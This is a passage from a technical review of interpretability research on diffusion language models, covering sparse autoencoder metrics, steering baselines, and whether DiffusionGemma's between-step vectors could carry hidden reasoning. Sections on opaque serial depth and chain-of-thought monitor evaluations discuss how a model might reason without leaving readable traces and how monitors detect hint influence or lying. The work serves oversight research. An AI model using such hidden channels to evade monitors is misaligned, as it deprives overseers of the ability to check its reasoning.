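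### A reconstruction score that a constant can inflate

Wang and colleagues evaluated their SAEs in two ways. Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}$$

The other measure is how much the model's loss changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation and the remaining layers run as usual. In both diffusion models, explained variance rose with the number of active features, and deeper layers needed more features to reach the same level. Results also degraded more in deep layers when the SAE was very sparse.

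The formula for explained variance has a problem. Variance normally means variation around an average, but the denominator here is the full squared length of $x$. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the denominator splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2$$

Only the second term differs between inputs. Suppose the constant part contributes 10,000 units and the varying part 100. An SAE that set $b_D = \mu$ and used no features would have an error of only 100 out of 10,100.

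| Share of the varying part captured | Error | Score by Wang and colleagues' formula | Score with the average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 0.990 | 0 |
| half | 50 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The SAE in the first row cannot distinguish any two inputs, yet it scores 0.99.

Wang and colleagues don't describe centring or rescaling the activations. Rescaling wouldn't help, because multiplying every activation by the same number changes the numerator and the denominator equally. They would have to subtract the average in the denominator, or compare each SAE's score with that of $\mu$ alone.

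A few unusual positions can also inflate the score. In some autoregressive models, certain tokens have activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one position in 2,000 has a squared length of 1,000,000 and the others have 100, that one position adds about 500 to the average, while all the others together add about 100. Taking the median score over positions would reduce this inflation, but subtracting $\mu$ would barely affect it.

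### A constant of this kind in LLaDA

LLaDA does have a large, nearly constant component. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) recorded LLaDA's activations on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, with four randomly masked copies of each. They found that one of the activation vector's 4,096 channels, number 3848, had a very large value at every token position through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times as large as the next largest channel. Llama 3.1, which has nearly the same architecture, had no channel that dominated in this way, and its largest channel changed from layer to layer.

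When Conzelmann and colleagues removed channel 3848 from LLaDA, its accuracy on a small set of GSM8K questions fell from 83% to 0%. The model wrote "buy" repeatedly when asked what 16 glasses would cost. Removing Llama's largest channel lowered its accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

Conzelmann and colleagues describe the channel both as similar to a constant bias and as an indispensable carrier of information. A value that never changes can't carry information about the input, but a model may still need it. Transformers like LLaDA divide each vector by its overall size before every attention and MLP part. In the example with 10,000 constant units and 100 varying ones, deleting the constant shortens the vector from about 100 to 10, so normalisation would make everything else about ten times as large. If their method removed the channel before this division, this rescaling alone could explain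 the repeated words. Setting the channel to its average value instead of zero would show whether its small variations matter.

The finding makes LLaDA's explained variance hard to trust in the early layers, and four of Wang and colleagues' six SAEs are in or near those layers (layers 1, 6, 11 and 16). How much the channel inflates the score depends on its share of the squared length, which Conzelmann and colleagues don't report. That share can't be calculated from the factor of five over the next channel alone, because more than 4,000 other channels also contribute.

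Their similarity measurements suggest that the share is large. LLaDA's early layers have almost identical activations, even when they are more than 15 layers apart, and much of this similarity disappears when the calculation leaves out channel 3848. If the channel makes up a share $s$ of the squared length in two layers, and the other channels have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the similarity of the full vectors is

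$$\text{similarity} = s + (1-s)\rho$$

For example, if the full similarity is 0.99 and $\rho = 0.8$, then $s = 0.95$, and an SAE that reproduced only that channel would score 0.95. These values are invented, so they show that inflation is plausible but don't measure it.

It probably doesn't affect Dream in the same way. Conzelmann and colleagues found that Dream's pattern of similarity between layers looks almost identical to Qwen's, with no collapse in the early layers. SAEs trained on Dream and LLaDA may therefore have similar explained variance at an early layer even if they capture very different amounts of what varies.

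To test whether diffusion training causes the collapse, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their objective. In the diffusion model, average similarity was 0.877 in the first four layers and 0.787 in the last four, compared with 0.818 and 0.829 in the autoregressive model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* attributes the collapse to the diffusion objective, and the comparison supports this for the similarity pattern. But neither small model has a dominant channel like LLaDA's, so the origin of channel 3848 is still unknown. Conzelmann and colleagues think such outliers appear only in much larger models.

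### Why would inserting an SAE lower the loss?

The loss measure doesn't have this weakness, but it gave a strange result in the shallow layers of Dream and LLaDA, where inserting an SAE with few active features lowered the model's loss. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen and LLaMA. An SAE receives only the activation it has to reconstruct, so it can't supply information about the text that the activation lacks.

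In LLaDA, the change in loss generally moved towards zero as the number of active features increased. The improvement therefore shrank as the SAE's reconstruction became more faithful, which suggests that it comes from what the SAE leaves out or distorts. Wang and colleagues don't explain the effect, and several causes are possible.

The SAE may make an overconfident model less confident. Suppose the model gives its top word a probability of 95% and is right 80% of the time. With only two possible words, its average loss is

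$$-0.8\ln 0.95 - 0.2\ln 0.05 = 0.64$$

If the SAE blurs an activation and this lowers the model's confidence to 80%, the loss falls to 0.50, although the model still chooses the same word every time. Researchers could test whether this explains the improvement by dividing the logits by whichever single number (a temperature) gives the lowest loss, both with and without the SAE. If the improvement disappears, the SAE was only correcting the model's confidence.

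Alternatively, the SAE may remove details that mislead the model. This seems most likely when the text is heavily masked and the few visible words are a poor guide to the missing ones. The factor $1/t$ in the loss gives every mask rate the same total weight, so texts with more than half their tokens hidden make up at least half of the average. Qwen almost never predicts with so little context, because it always has the full text to the left. If removing misleading details explains the improvement, the improvement should be largest at high mask rates. Sparse features aren't needed if replacing the SAE with a different kind of compression, such as a projection onto the directions of greatest variance, lowers the loss as much at the same reconstruction error.

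The training text could also matter. The SAEs were trained on the Common Pile, so their reconstructions may pull activations towards what is typical of that collection, which would help on other text from it. Qwen's SAEs had the same advantage, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why the diffusion models would benefit more. The explanation would gain support if the improvement disappeared on a different kind of text.

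Finally, the loss is noisy. In a 1,000-token passage with a mask rate of 1%, only about ten tokens count towards the loss, each with a weight of 100, so a few such passages can move the average considerably. Using the same masks with and without the SAE reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. The effect appears in two models, so chance probably doesn't fully explain it, but repeating the measurement with new masks would take little compute.

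LLaDA's large channel can't explain the drop in loss in both models, since Dream shows the same drop without the collapsed layers. LLaDA does seem to tolerate damage to its early layers. When Conzelmann and colleagues set half its weights to zero, removing more from the early layers gave an 8.4% better result than removing more from the deep layers. Doing the same to Llama gave an 8.4% worse result. This tolerance could explain why a crude reconstruction does little harm in LLaDA, but not why it lowers the loss.

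Two further experiments would narrow the possibilities. The first would replace every vector at masked positions with $b_D$, using no features. All masked positions start from the same embedding, so this may discard little information after a layer or two, and later layers can still collect context through attention. If the loss still falls, the learned features are not the cause. The second would train SAEs on Conzelmann and colleagues' pair of small models. The two models share the same data and architecture, so an improvement in only one of them would be much stronger evidence that the training objective is responsible.

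### What do the features respond to?

Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 5 million tokens and gave GPT-4o-mini the passages where each feature was most active, with the activating words marked. GPT-4o-mini wrote a one-sentence description of the feature, then used it to predict which unmarked passages would activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

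Wang and colleagues report four examples but no average score. Each used 14 test passages, four of which activated the feature. The last row adds a judge that always answers "none".

| Description | Active passages found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ht" | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The Internet of Things | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Single-letter variables in mathematical notation | 3 of 4 | 3 | 0.71 |
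| The letter "e" | 4 of 4 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Always "none" | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.71 |

The description of the mathematical feature contains some information, but it scores no better than always answering "none". The average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages would be a better score to report, because it is 0.73 for that description and 0.50 for always answering "none". By the same measure, the description of the "e" feature is useless.

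In their ICML 2026 summary, Wang and colleagues mention features related to topics, languages and styles. Three of the four examples are about spelling or notation, so they don't show how common broader concepts are.

Descriptions are also harder to interpret when the SAE was trained on masked positions. A feature active at the word "lighthouse" may recognise its spelling if the word is visible, or help to predict it if the word is masked. With Dream's one-position offset, marking the activating position could also highlight the word before the relevant one, so the language model might describe the wrong word. Separate descriptions for masked and visible positions, with the predicted word marked, would avoid both problems.

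### Features under three decoding orders

SAEs can also show how a position's representation changes during generation. Wang and colleagues had Dream answer 800 GSM8K questions in 128 steps, committing one token per step. They tried three decoding orders:

| Order | Position committed next | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any masked position | 8% |
| Margin | the largest gap between the top two probabilities | 56% |
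| Entropy | the least spread-out distribution | 59% |

At each position, they took the features with the largest activations and measured their Jaccard similarity to those from the previous step. This is the same calculation as Kong and colleagues' edge overlap. If the strongest four features change from A, B, C, D to A, B, C, E, the two sets share three of five distinct features, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6.

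With random order, the features changed only slightly from step to step. With the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the sampler had committed the token. The strongest feature was mostly stable under all three orders, so the changes were largely among the weaker ones.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that these feature changes are a useful signal of how well a decoding order will perform. But they compare only three orders, and the two successful ones behave alike, so the evidence is effectively a comparison between random and confidence-based decoding, which differ in many ways besides feature changes.

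The decoding order determines which words are filled in at each step, and those words affect both the features and the answer. Random order scatters the early words across the sequence, often before there is enough context to choose them well. The resulting text may be poor and provide little useful context for the masked positions. In that case, the bad text would cause both the low accuracy and the small feature changes, and making the features change more wouldn't improve accuracy.

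The average at masked positions also covers different positions under each order. A confidence-based sampler unmasks the easy positions first and leaves the hard ones, while a random sampler unmasks both at the same rate. Tracking the same positions under all three orders would keep this difference from affecting the comparison.

A stronger test of the signal would compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, generated in the same order. If feature changes still predicted success, they would at least reflect more than the researcher's choice of sampler. To show that the features affect success, researchers would have to change them directly while keeping the committed words the same.

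Wang and colleagues also interpret the continued changes in deep layers as a sign that bidirectional attention has a stronger effect under the confidence-based orders. But in Dream, a filled position still predicts the next word if that word is masked, so its vector can change because that prediction changes, even when the representation of its own word stays the same. Measuring the changes separately for filled positions before a mask and filled positions before a visible word would help distinguish the two explanations. Another problem is that following a position from masked to filled requires applying an SAE to both kinds of position, while each of Wang and colleagues' SAEs was trained on only one.

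### From base Dream to instruction-tuned Dream

Training 36 SAEs for every new version of a model takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the SAEs for base Dream also work on its instruction-tuned version. They compared base Dream's SAEs for masked positions with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model.

At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the base and native SAEs had nearly the same effect on the instruction-tuned model's loss. At layer 27, the base SAE did worse, raising the loss much more than the native SAE did on 30-token answers that the instruction-tuned model generated. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model's deepest representations lack directions that the instruction-tuned model needs.

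Layer 27 is probably Dream's last layer, which could explain part of this result without any special change in the representation. Later layers can partly compensate for an error at layer 10, but no layers would remain to correct an error at layer 27. Adding errors of the same size in random directions at several layers would show how much more sensitive the last one is.

Explained variance doesn't reliably predict the effect on the loss either. When Wang and colleagues inserted both sets of autoencoders into base Dream, the loss changed in very similar ways, even though explained variance differed more clearly at layer 1.

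These results show that, in most layers, the base SAEs can still reconstruct the activations that matter, but not that each feature keeps its meaning. A feature for polite phrases could become part of the model's refusals after instruction tuning, and the SAE would reconstruct the activations equally well. Applying the automated descriptions to the same features in both models would test this.

The same method could measure the effect of converting Qwen into Dream, which is a much bigger change than instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues already have SAEs trained on the same text at the same six layers of both models. Inserting Qwen's SAEs into Dream, first on complete text and then at increasing mask rates, would show at which layers and mask rates the inherited features stop being sufficient.

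### Are SAEs better than simpler methods?

Wang and colleagues did not test any steering method that works without an SAE, so their results do not show whether SAEs steer diffusion language models better than such methods do. They took part of their steering protocol from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for autoregressive models on which, according to its title, even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

Zhou and colleagues did make this comparison on diffusion models. For each attribute they chose 20 features that differed clearly between two sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. They then added

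$$\Delta x = \alpha \sum_{j \in F} \delta_j v_j$$

where $F$ is the set of 20 features and $\delta_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average activation between the two sets. When they steer one attribute, this is usually a fixed direction, much like a difference of means, except that it includes only what the selected features represent. Zhou and colleagues also kept the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so a poor reconstruction did no damage by itself.

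The simpler methods were a difference of means, the weight vector of a linear probe, the direction of greatest variance (PCA), and an instruction in the prompt. The table shows their results for steering two or three attributes at once. As in the single-attribute results, each cell gives the classifier's confidence and the fluency rating.

| | MDLM | SEDD | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.2%, 2.32 | 33.3%, 2.23 | 35.1%, 3.56 | 30.8%, 3.75 |
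| SAE, constant | 75.8%, 2.00 | 89.7%, 1.99 | 84.1%, 2.20 | 95.3%, 1.69 |
| SAE, scheduled | 78.0%, 2.01 | 88.6%, 2.11 | 76.5%, 2.75 | 95.8%, 1.34 |
| Difference of means | 77.3%, 1.40 | 92.2%, 2.02 | 48.1%, 3.48 | 84.7%, 2.23 |
| Probe | 76.8%, 1.19 | 84.6%, 1.83 | 44.0%, 3.60 | 78.3%, 2.72 |
| PCA | 24.8%, 1.39 | 45.3%, 2.25 | 39.6%, 3.57 | 41.9%, 2.81 |
| Prompt | not tested | not tested | 57.0%, 3.19 | 53.5%, 3.41 |

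SAE steering has a clear advantage in MDLM, where it reaches about the same confidence as the difference of means with much better fluency. In SEDD, the difference of means is at least as good as constant SAE steering on both confidence and fluency. In LLaDA, SAE steering is the only method with a strong effect, but it also lowers fluency the most.

On Dream, the simpler methods compare better when fluency is considered along with confidence. Text with a fluency score of 1.34 out of 5 is close to unreadable. Both SAE fluency averages are also below the intended minimum of 1.88, half of Dream's original fluency. The probe's text, with a fluency of 2.72 and a confidence of 78.3%, is probably more useful in practice.

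Zhou and colleagues conclude that SAEs steer more consistently across models because their features are more specific. A simpler possibility, based on the formula, is that any method of discarding most of a difference of means might help. They could test this by keeping a similar amount of the difference in randomly chosen SAE features, or in the directions of greatest variance.

Zhou and colleagues also used SAE features to compare models. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different losses, and their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. MDLM's features were more similar to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which are much larger but use the same type of loss. They conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture. One pair of models with different losses is weak evidence for this, especially since two SAEs trained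 on the same model can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Measuring the similarity between two such SAEs would help show what counts as a high score.

A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models together, so there are no separate sets to match. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using 100 million pairs of activations from corresponding tokens. No one seems to have published a crosscoder or a transcoder for a diffusion language model. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input.

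Qwen and Dream would be an obvious pair for a crosscoder because they share a vocabulary, but the researcher would still have to choose which activations to pair. On complete text, both models' vectors at a word come from a visible word. Pairing their vectors at the position before a hidden word in masked text would instead compare how the two models predict that word.

LLaDA would be harder to include in a crosscoder. The crosscoder study rescales both models' activations to a similar typical length so that they contribute equally to training. In LLaDA's early layers, channel 3848 could account for most of that length, so the activations that vary between inputs would have little influence on what the crosscoder learns. Subtracting each model's average activation before rescaling would largely avoid this.

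## What passes between denoising steps, and can people read it?

Sparse autoencoders, like the other tools, examine activations within a single run of the network. Between runs, LLaDA and Dream pass on only tokens, so people can read everything that goes from one step to the next, even if an early canvas is mostly masks. DiffusionGemma also passes on a vector for each canvas position, and people can't read these vectors directly.

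The vectors can hold much more information than the tokens. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 18 bits. A vector of 2,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 32,000 bits. In principle, a model could use that capacity to reason without leaving any trace in the text, which would be a problem for anyone who oversees AI models by reading what they write.

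### Self-conditioning

DiffusionGemma builds each vector from its own predictions. At every canvas position it turns the logits into probabilities, averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary using those probabilities as weights, and passes the result through a small MLP:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logits}}{\tau}\right), \qquad s = \sum_v \hat p_v\, e_v, \qquad z = \text{MLP}(s)$$

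Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the maximum number of steps. The next step adds $z$ to the embedding of the token on the canvas at that position. The first step has no earlier predictions, so $z$ is zero.

Suppose the model gives "lamp" a probability of 0.7 and "torch" 0.3, and that their embeddings have only two numbers each, (2, 0) and (1, 2). Then

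$$s = 0.7 \times (2, 0) + 0.3 \times (1, 2) = (1.7,\ 0.6)$$

The entropy of this prediction is 0.61 nats, well over the sampler's budget of 0.1 for the whole canvas, so the position would normally get a random token, such as "Tuesday". The next step receives the embedding of "Tuesday" plus the vector computed from (1.7, 0.6), so the model's prediction passes to the next step even though the canvas doesn't show it. In LLaDA, a position with the same prediction would become a mask again, and the next run would have to predict "lamp" and "torch" again from the surrounding text.

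Lowering the temperature gradually reduces the runner-up's probability. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1 become 0.74 and 0.26 at 0.8, and 0.89 and 0.11 at 0.4.

A researcher doesn't have to decode $s$, because the probabilities that produce it are available one operation earlier. But each position has 262,000 of them, nearly all tiny, and a list that long is hardly readable either. Whether people can read what passes between steps therefore depends on how many of these probabilities the model needs.

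### Opaque serial depth

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. One argument for monitoring it is that a transformer can do only a limited number of sequential operations in one run, so any long reasoning has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative.

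They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers each, and measure the longest path through it. Operations that can run side by side count once. Adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, because the additions can proceed in pairs. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output:

| Part | Multiply | Add | Apply ReLU | Depth |
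|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | none | 3 |

The total depth is 9. If people could read the values in the second hidden layer, the opaque serial depth, which is the longest stretch without a readable state, would be $2 + 4 = 6$.

In an autoregressive model, each new token is a readable state, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single run, however long the answer. The same holds for LLaDA if the tokens on a half-finished canvas count as readable. For DiffusionGemma, the depth depends on the vectors. Engels and colleagues calculated it both ways, for texts of 256,000 tokens:

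| | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps readable | 23,571 | 23,571 / 21,235 = 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, state between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 608,016 / 21,235 = 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, the ratio would fall to about 7 to 10. The path also ends when the canvas is finished, since the next one starts with zero vectors and receives only the finished tokens.

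The worst-case ratio is only 28.6 for 48 steps, probably in part because the program that computed the bounds counts a sorting operation. Gemma 4 26B A4B and DiffusionGemma are both mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs. The program counts the sorting of tokens by MLP, although Engels and colleagues explain that this adds no real depth. Sorting adds more to the bound when there are more tokens, so it probably inflates the figure for Gemma 4, which processes the whole text, more than the figure for a denoising step on 256 tokens. Without it, the ratio could be closer to 48.

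Whether to use 1.1 or 28.6 depends partly on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the state, or considering whether training pushed the state to resemble human text. They count mixtures of tokens as readable when a model uses them only after ordinary training. DiffusionGemma is less clear because Google trained it to use them.

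Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, apply a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count a state as readable only if it consists of tokens, or similar human-readable output, whose meanings come from pre-training. By this rule, LLaDA and Dream have low opaque serial depth, and DiffusionGemma has high depth whatever experiments on its vectors show. The advantage of the rule is that a developer can apply it before training a model.

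### Discarding most of the probabilities

Engels and colleagues tested how many of the probabilities DiffusionGemma needs. Before computing each vector, they kept either the $k$ most probable tokens or all tokens above a probability cut-off, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

Suppose "lamp" has a probability of 0.7, "torch" has 0.2, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.1, none with more than 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.03, "lamp" and "torch" keep their values and every other token gets about 0.0000004. The vector then doesn't show which of the unlikely tokens the model preferred.

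They did this at every position and step while the model worked on programming, mathematics and science benchmarks. Keeping only the top eight tokens matched the unmodified model, as did using a cut-off of 0.03. If the surviving tokens are readable, this result justifies the lower depth figure in the table.

These are average scores, so the model could still depend on the discarded probabilities for a few problems. Engels and colleagues list finding such problems as an open question.

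### What were the surviving tokens?

To see whether the surviving tokens made sense, Engels and colleagues generated answers to 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At every step they compared the tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched or was similar to a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away. "Similar" meant being among a token's 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding matrix.

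With the 0.03 cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even at the earliest steps. Many of the top eight tokens were unexplained, especially late in denoising. By then the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, so the other seven are arbitrary tokens with tiny probabilities. Engels and colleagues think these are probably noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

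In a summary of the work, Engels, McDougall and colleagues point out that the unexplained tokens above the cut-off may still be readable, for example as guesses at a differently worded sentence. The 85% could also be too high. Commas and words like "the" are so common that many would match something within ten positions by chance. Comparing the tokens with the finished text of an unrelated answer would show how often this happens. Words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings, so the similarity rule might count a change from "yes" to "no" as explained, even though a monitor should notice it.

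Some of the matches at nearby positions come from what Engels and colleagues call token smearing. The model may predict that a word will appear but not exactly where, so it gives the word some probability at several neighbouring positions. When they asked the model for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the probability of "bracket" was spread over much of the function's written description before the word settled into place. Line breaks and commas are often smeared too. If "bracket" has a probability of 0.25 at each of four positions, the expected number of occurrences is one, which suggests a single word whose position is undecided.

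Smearing requires a word that the model can predict in advance. Engels and colleagues saw no smearing when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which each number has to be calculated from the one before.

Whole sequences can also be smeared across positions. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, DiffusionGemma at first split its probability about equally between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. The two-digit answer needs an extra position, so all the words after it were also split between two positions.

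Several candidate sequences held at once are harder to read than a single smeared word, because the probabilities at each position don't show which tokens belong together. Two candidate tokens at each of ten positions give 1,024 possible combinations, and perhaps only two of those are sentences the model represents. Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and chooses between them later. In the cases they found, the alternatives differed mainly in spacing. They suspected that the model might also keep two sequences with quite different meanings, but found no convincing evidence.

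### Keeping only the top token

The researchers who moved the Jacobian lens, probes and steering directions from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma also repeated the truncation test. With the truncated probabilities, the model often got stuck writing the same token over and over and never reached an answer. They suspected that the sampler was to blame and made it gentler:

| | Default | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
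| Maximum steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy budget per step | 0.1 | 0.02 |

This prevented most of the loops, and the model then performed well even when they kept only the most probable token at each position. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives some independent support for the idea that the sampler caused the loops. An earlier version of the model, from before reinforcement learning, often fell into such loops at 48 steps without truncation.

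Despite this result, the runners-up may still be useful at the default settings. A gentler sampler accepts fewer uncertain tokens at once and gives the model more steps, so the model can rely more on the canvas. The full probabilities may be the reason DiffusionGemma can finish in a dozen steps. Comparing full and truncated probabilities at several step limits would show whether the full ones save steps.

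### Two cases where runners-up matter

The same researchers looked for tasks in which the model uses more than its top token. In one, they asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter from A to W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually answered "G, J". Partway through denoising, they raised the probability of another letter, such as H, at the first position, but kept G as the top token. One step later, K had become more likely at the second position and J less likely. In the run they illustrate, the answer changed from J to K.

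They also added several letters at once. The matching answers all rose together more often than chance would predict, so the model seems able to shift several letters in parallel. The researchers suggest a simple mechanism. If the model represents the alphabet as points on a circle, moving three places is a rotation $R$, and a rotation acts on a mixture in the same way as on each of its parts:

$$R(0.7\,e_G + 0.3\,e_H) = 0.7\,e_J + 0.3\,e_K$$

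There was no significant effect when the task was to multiply the letter's place by three or take an absolute value. This fits the explanation, since tripling an angle isn't a linear operation on points of a circle. However, nobody has shown that the model uses a circle here.

The letter task shows that DiffusionGemma can calculate with a runner-up that a researcher has inserted. To test whether it also does so by itself, the researchers asked it for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words are the same in reverse order. For the first few steps the canvas contained "All leaves fall when leaves fall all," then it changed to "All for one and one for all." The second sentence started with almost no probability and gained it gradually while the first was still more probable. Removing the second sentence's probability partway through could prevent the change.

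The second sentence is a palindrome, but the first isn't, because its second word is "leaves" and its second-to-last is "fall". So the runner-up was the correct answer, and deleting it at the wrong moment would have left the model with an incorrect one. The two sentences also differ in meaning, so this looks like the kind of sequence smearing that Engels and colleagues had looked for but did not find.

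How much we can learn about the vectors from the palindrome result depends on where the words were removed. Removing them from the vectors alone would test whether the model uses the vectors. If the removal also kept the sampler from drawing those words, it would prevent the change whether or not the model used the vectors.

Both cases show that the top token isn't always enough. The runners-up were ordinary letters and words that anyone could read from the probabilities, so neither case shows hidden reasoning. Such cases seem to be rare, since the researchers couldn't easily find similar parallel computation elsewhere.

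### Can a monitor tell what the model did?

Readable states are useful for oversight only if they reveal what a monitor needs to know. Engels and colleagues tested this on the finished text with evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A monitor, itself a language model, reads the model's chain of thought and answer and tries to work out something about how the model got there. Of the 12 available datasets, six allowed a comparison:

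| Type | What the monitor looks for | Datasets compared |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Signs that a change to the prompt affected the answer | Science and mathematics questions with a hint (DAFT, GPQA); GPQA with the hint in cipher; moral anecdotes with the user's opinion that the writer is in the wrong |
| Process | A theorem or other step that every solution needs | AIME mathematics; GPQA physics |
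| Outcome | Lying about a chart task whose image is missing | None, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved |

The other five intervention datasets were left out because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change. The score, called G-mean², runs from 0 to 1 and is normally the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

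Engels and colleagues conclude from the scores that DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 are similarly monitorable. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every evaluation, which should have put it at a disadvantage because shorter chains are generally harder to monitor.

This is good news about DiffusionGemma's finished text, but the monitor wasn't given the vectors, so the result isn't evidence that they are readable. The answers also spanned many canvases, and only finished text passed between them, so these tasks may have barely tested what happens within a canvas.

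Finished text can leave out a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor could see the 3 in the intermediate predictions but not in the answer. Recording those predictions at every step would help, but monitoring would cost more because there would be far more text to read.

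### Would this hold for other models?

Several features of DiffusionGemma probably make its vectors easy to read. One is that the vector $s$ is always an average of token embeddings, so tokens are a natural way to describe it. COCONUT, a method for reasoning without text, instead feeds the model's last hidden state back into its first layer, and that state need not resemble any token.

Averaging doesn't rule out hidden information, because small changes to the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens could move the vector in almost any direction. The truncation tests address this by removing those changes, and the model still does well on the benchmarks.

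DiffusionGemma also started with Gemma 4's weights, so its token embeddings already had meanings learned from ordinary text. A model trained from scratch with self-conditioning might use mixtures of tokens for something other than listing alternatives.

Engels and colleagues also warn that large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, could make the vectors less readable. DiffusionGemma has already had some reinforcement learning. According to the technical report, this stage steadily lowered the entropy of the model's predictions because it also trained the model to finish in fewer steps. When one token has nearly all the probability, the vector contains little besides that token, so this training may have made the vectors easier to read. Heavier training could have the opposite effect if unlikely tokens proved useful for storing intermediate results.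 Repeating the truncation test on the model from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the vectors have become more or less readable so far.

Sheffield and colleagues are more sceptical. They think this kind of interpretability work is worthwhile but unlikely to replace a readable chain of thought, and they predict it will become less effective as models grow.

They also doubt that low depth guarantees legible reasoning, even in models that pass only tokens between steps. They suspect that text diffusion models will reason much less legibly than autoregressive ones, because the reasoning can involve the whole canvas at once and the intermediate text is likely to look garbled. They expect the difference to grow if developers train such models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

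One remedy they consider is to count a state as readable only if each run of the network adds a small amount of text, such as a sentence rather than 10,000 tokens. They left this requirement out because they don't currently expect it to make much difference. They also mention that it might give a model more reason to pack hidden information into each token, because the model would have less room for text.

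Sheffield and colleagues don't test these predictions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the same concern with a canvas that reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. Anyone can read both, but can't tell from them why the answer changed. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency (understanding the states) from algorithmic transparency (understanding how the model got from one state to another). They consider DiffusionGemma less algorithmically transparent than a comparable autoregressive model. The technical report cites their work as evidence that the model's "algorithmic transparency" is intact, which is a stronger claim than they make.

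Engels and colleagues propose repeating the monitorability tests on problems the model can reason through in fewer than 256 tokens. All the reasoning would then happen within one canvas, where Sheffield and colleagues' doubts apply most. A similar test on LLaDA would show whether reasoning becomes harder to follow even when only tokens pass between steps.

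## Which tokens caused this one, when text order is not the order of computation?

People may be able to read every state between denoising steps without knowing why one state led to the next. Token attribution means finding the words responsible for a given word in the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token attribution method as a function that scores each part of the input for its influence on the generated text. If a summary contains a false date, these scores might show whether the date came from the source document or from the model's own previous sentence.

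### What could have caused a token?

An autoregressive model's log probability for an answer is a sum with one term per token, so each token has one score. In every run, a token's possible causes are the prompt and the tokens to its left.

A researcher still has to decide which items on the list can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of this choice on an autoregressive model with 120 short factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated words received 29% of the total, the question received 25%, and formatting tokens and a system prompt received the rest. The question's share may understate its influence, because the model generated those words in response to it. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five highest-ranked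 prompt tokens changed.

A masked diffusion model commits tokens in groups. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the token at position $i$ of the answer, $C_k$ the set of positions that the sampler fills at step $k$, and $z_k$ the canvas before that step, the corresponding sum is

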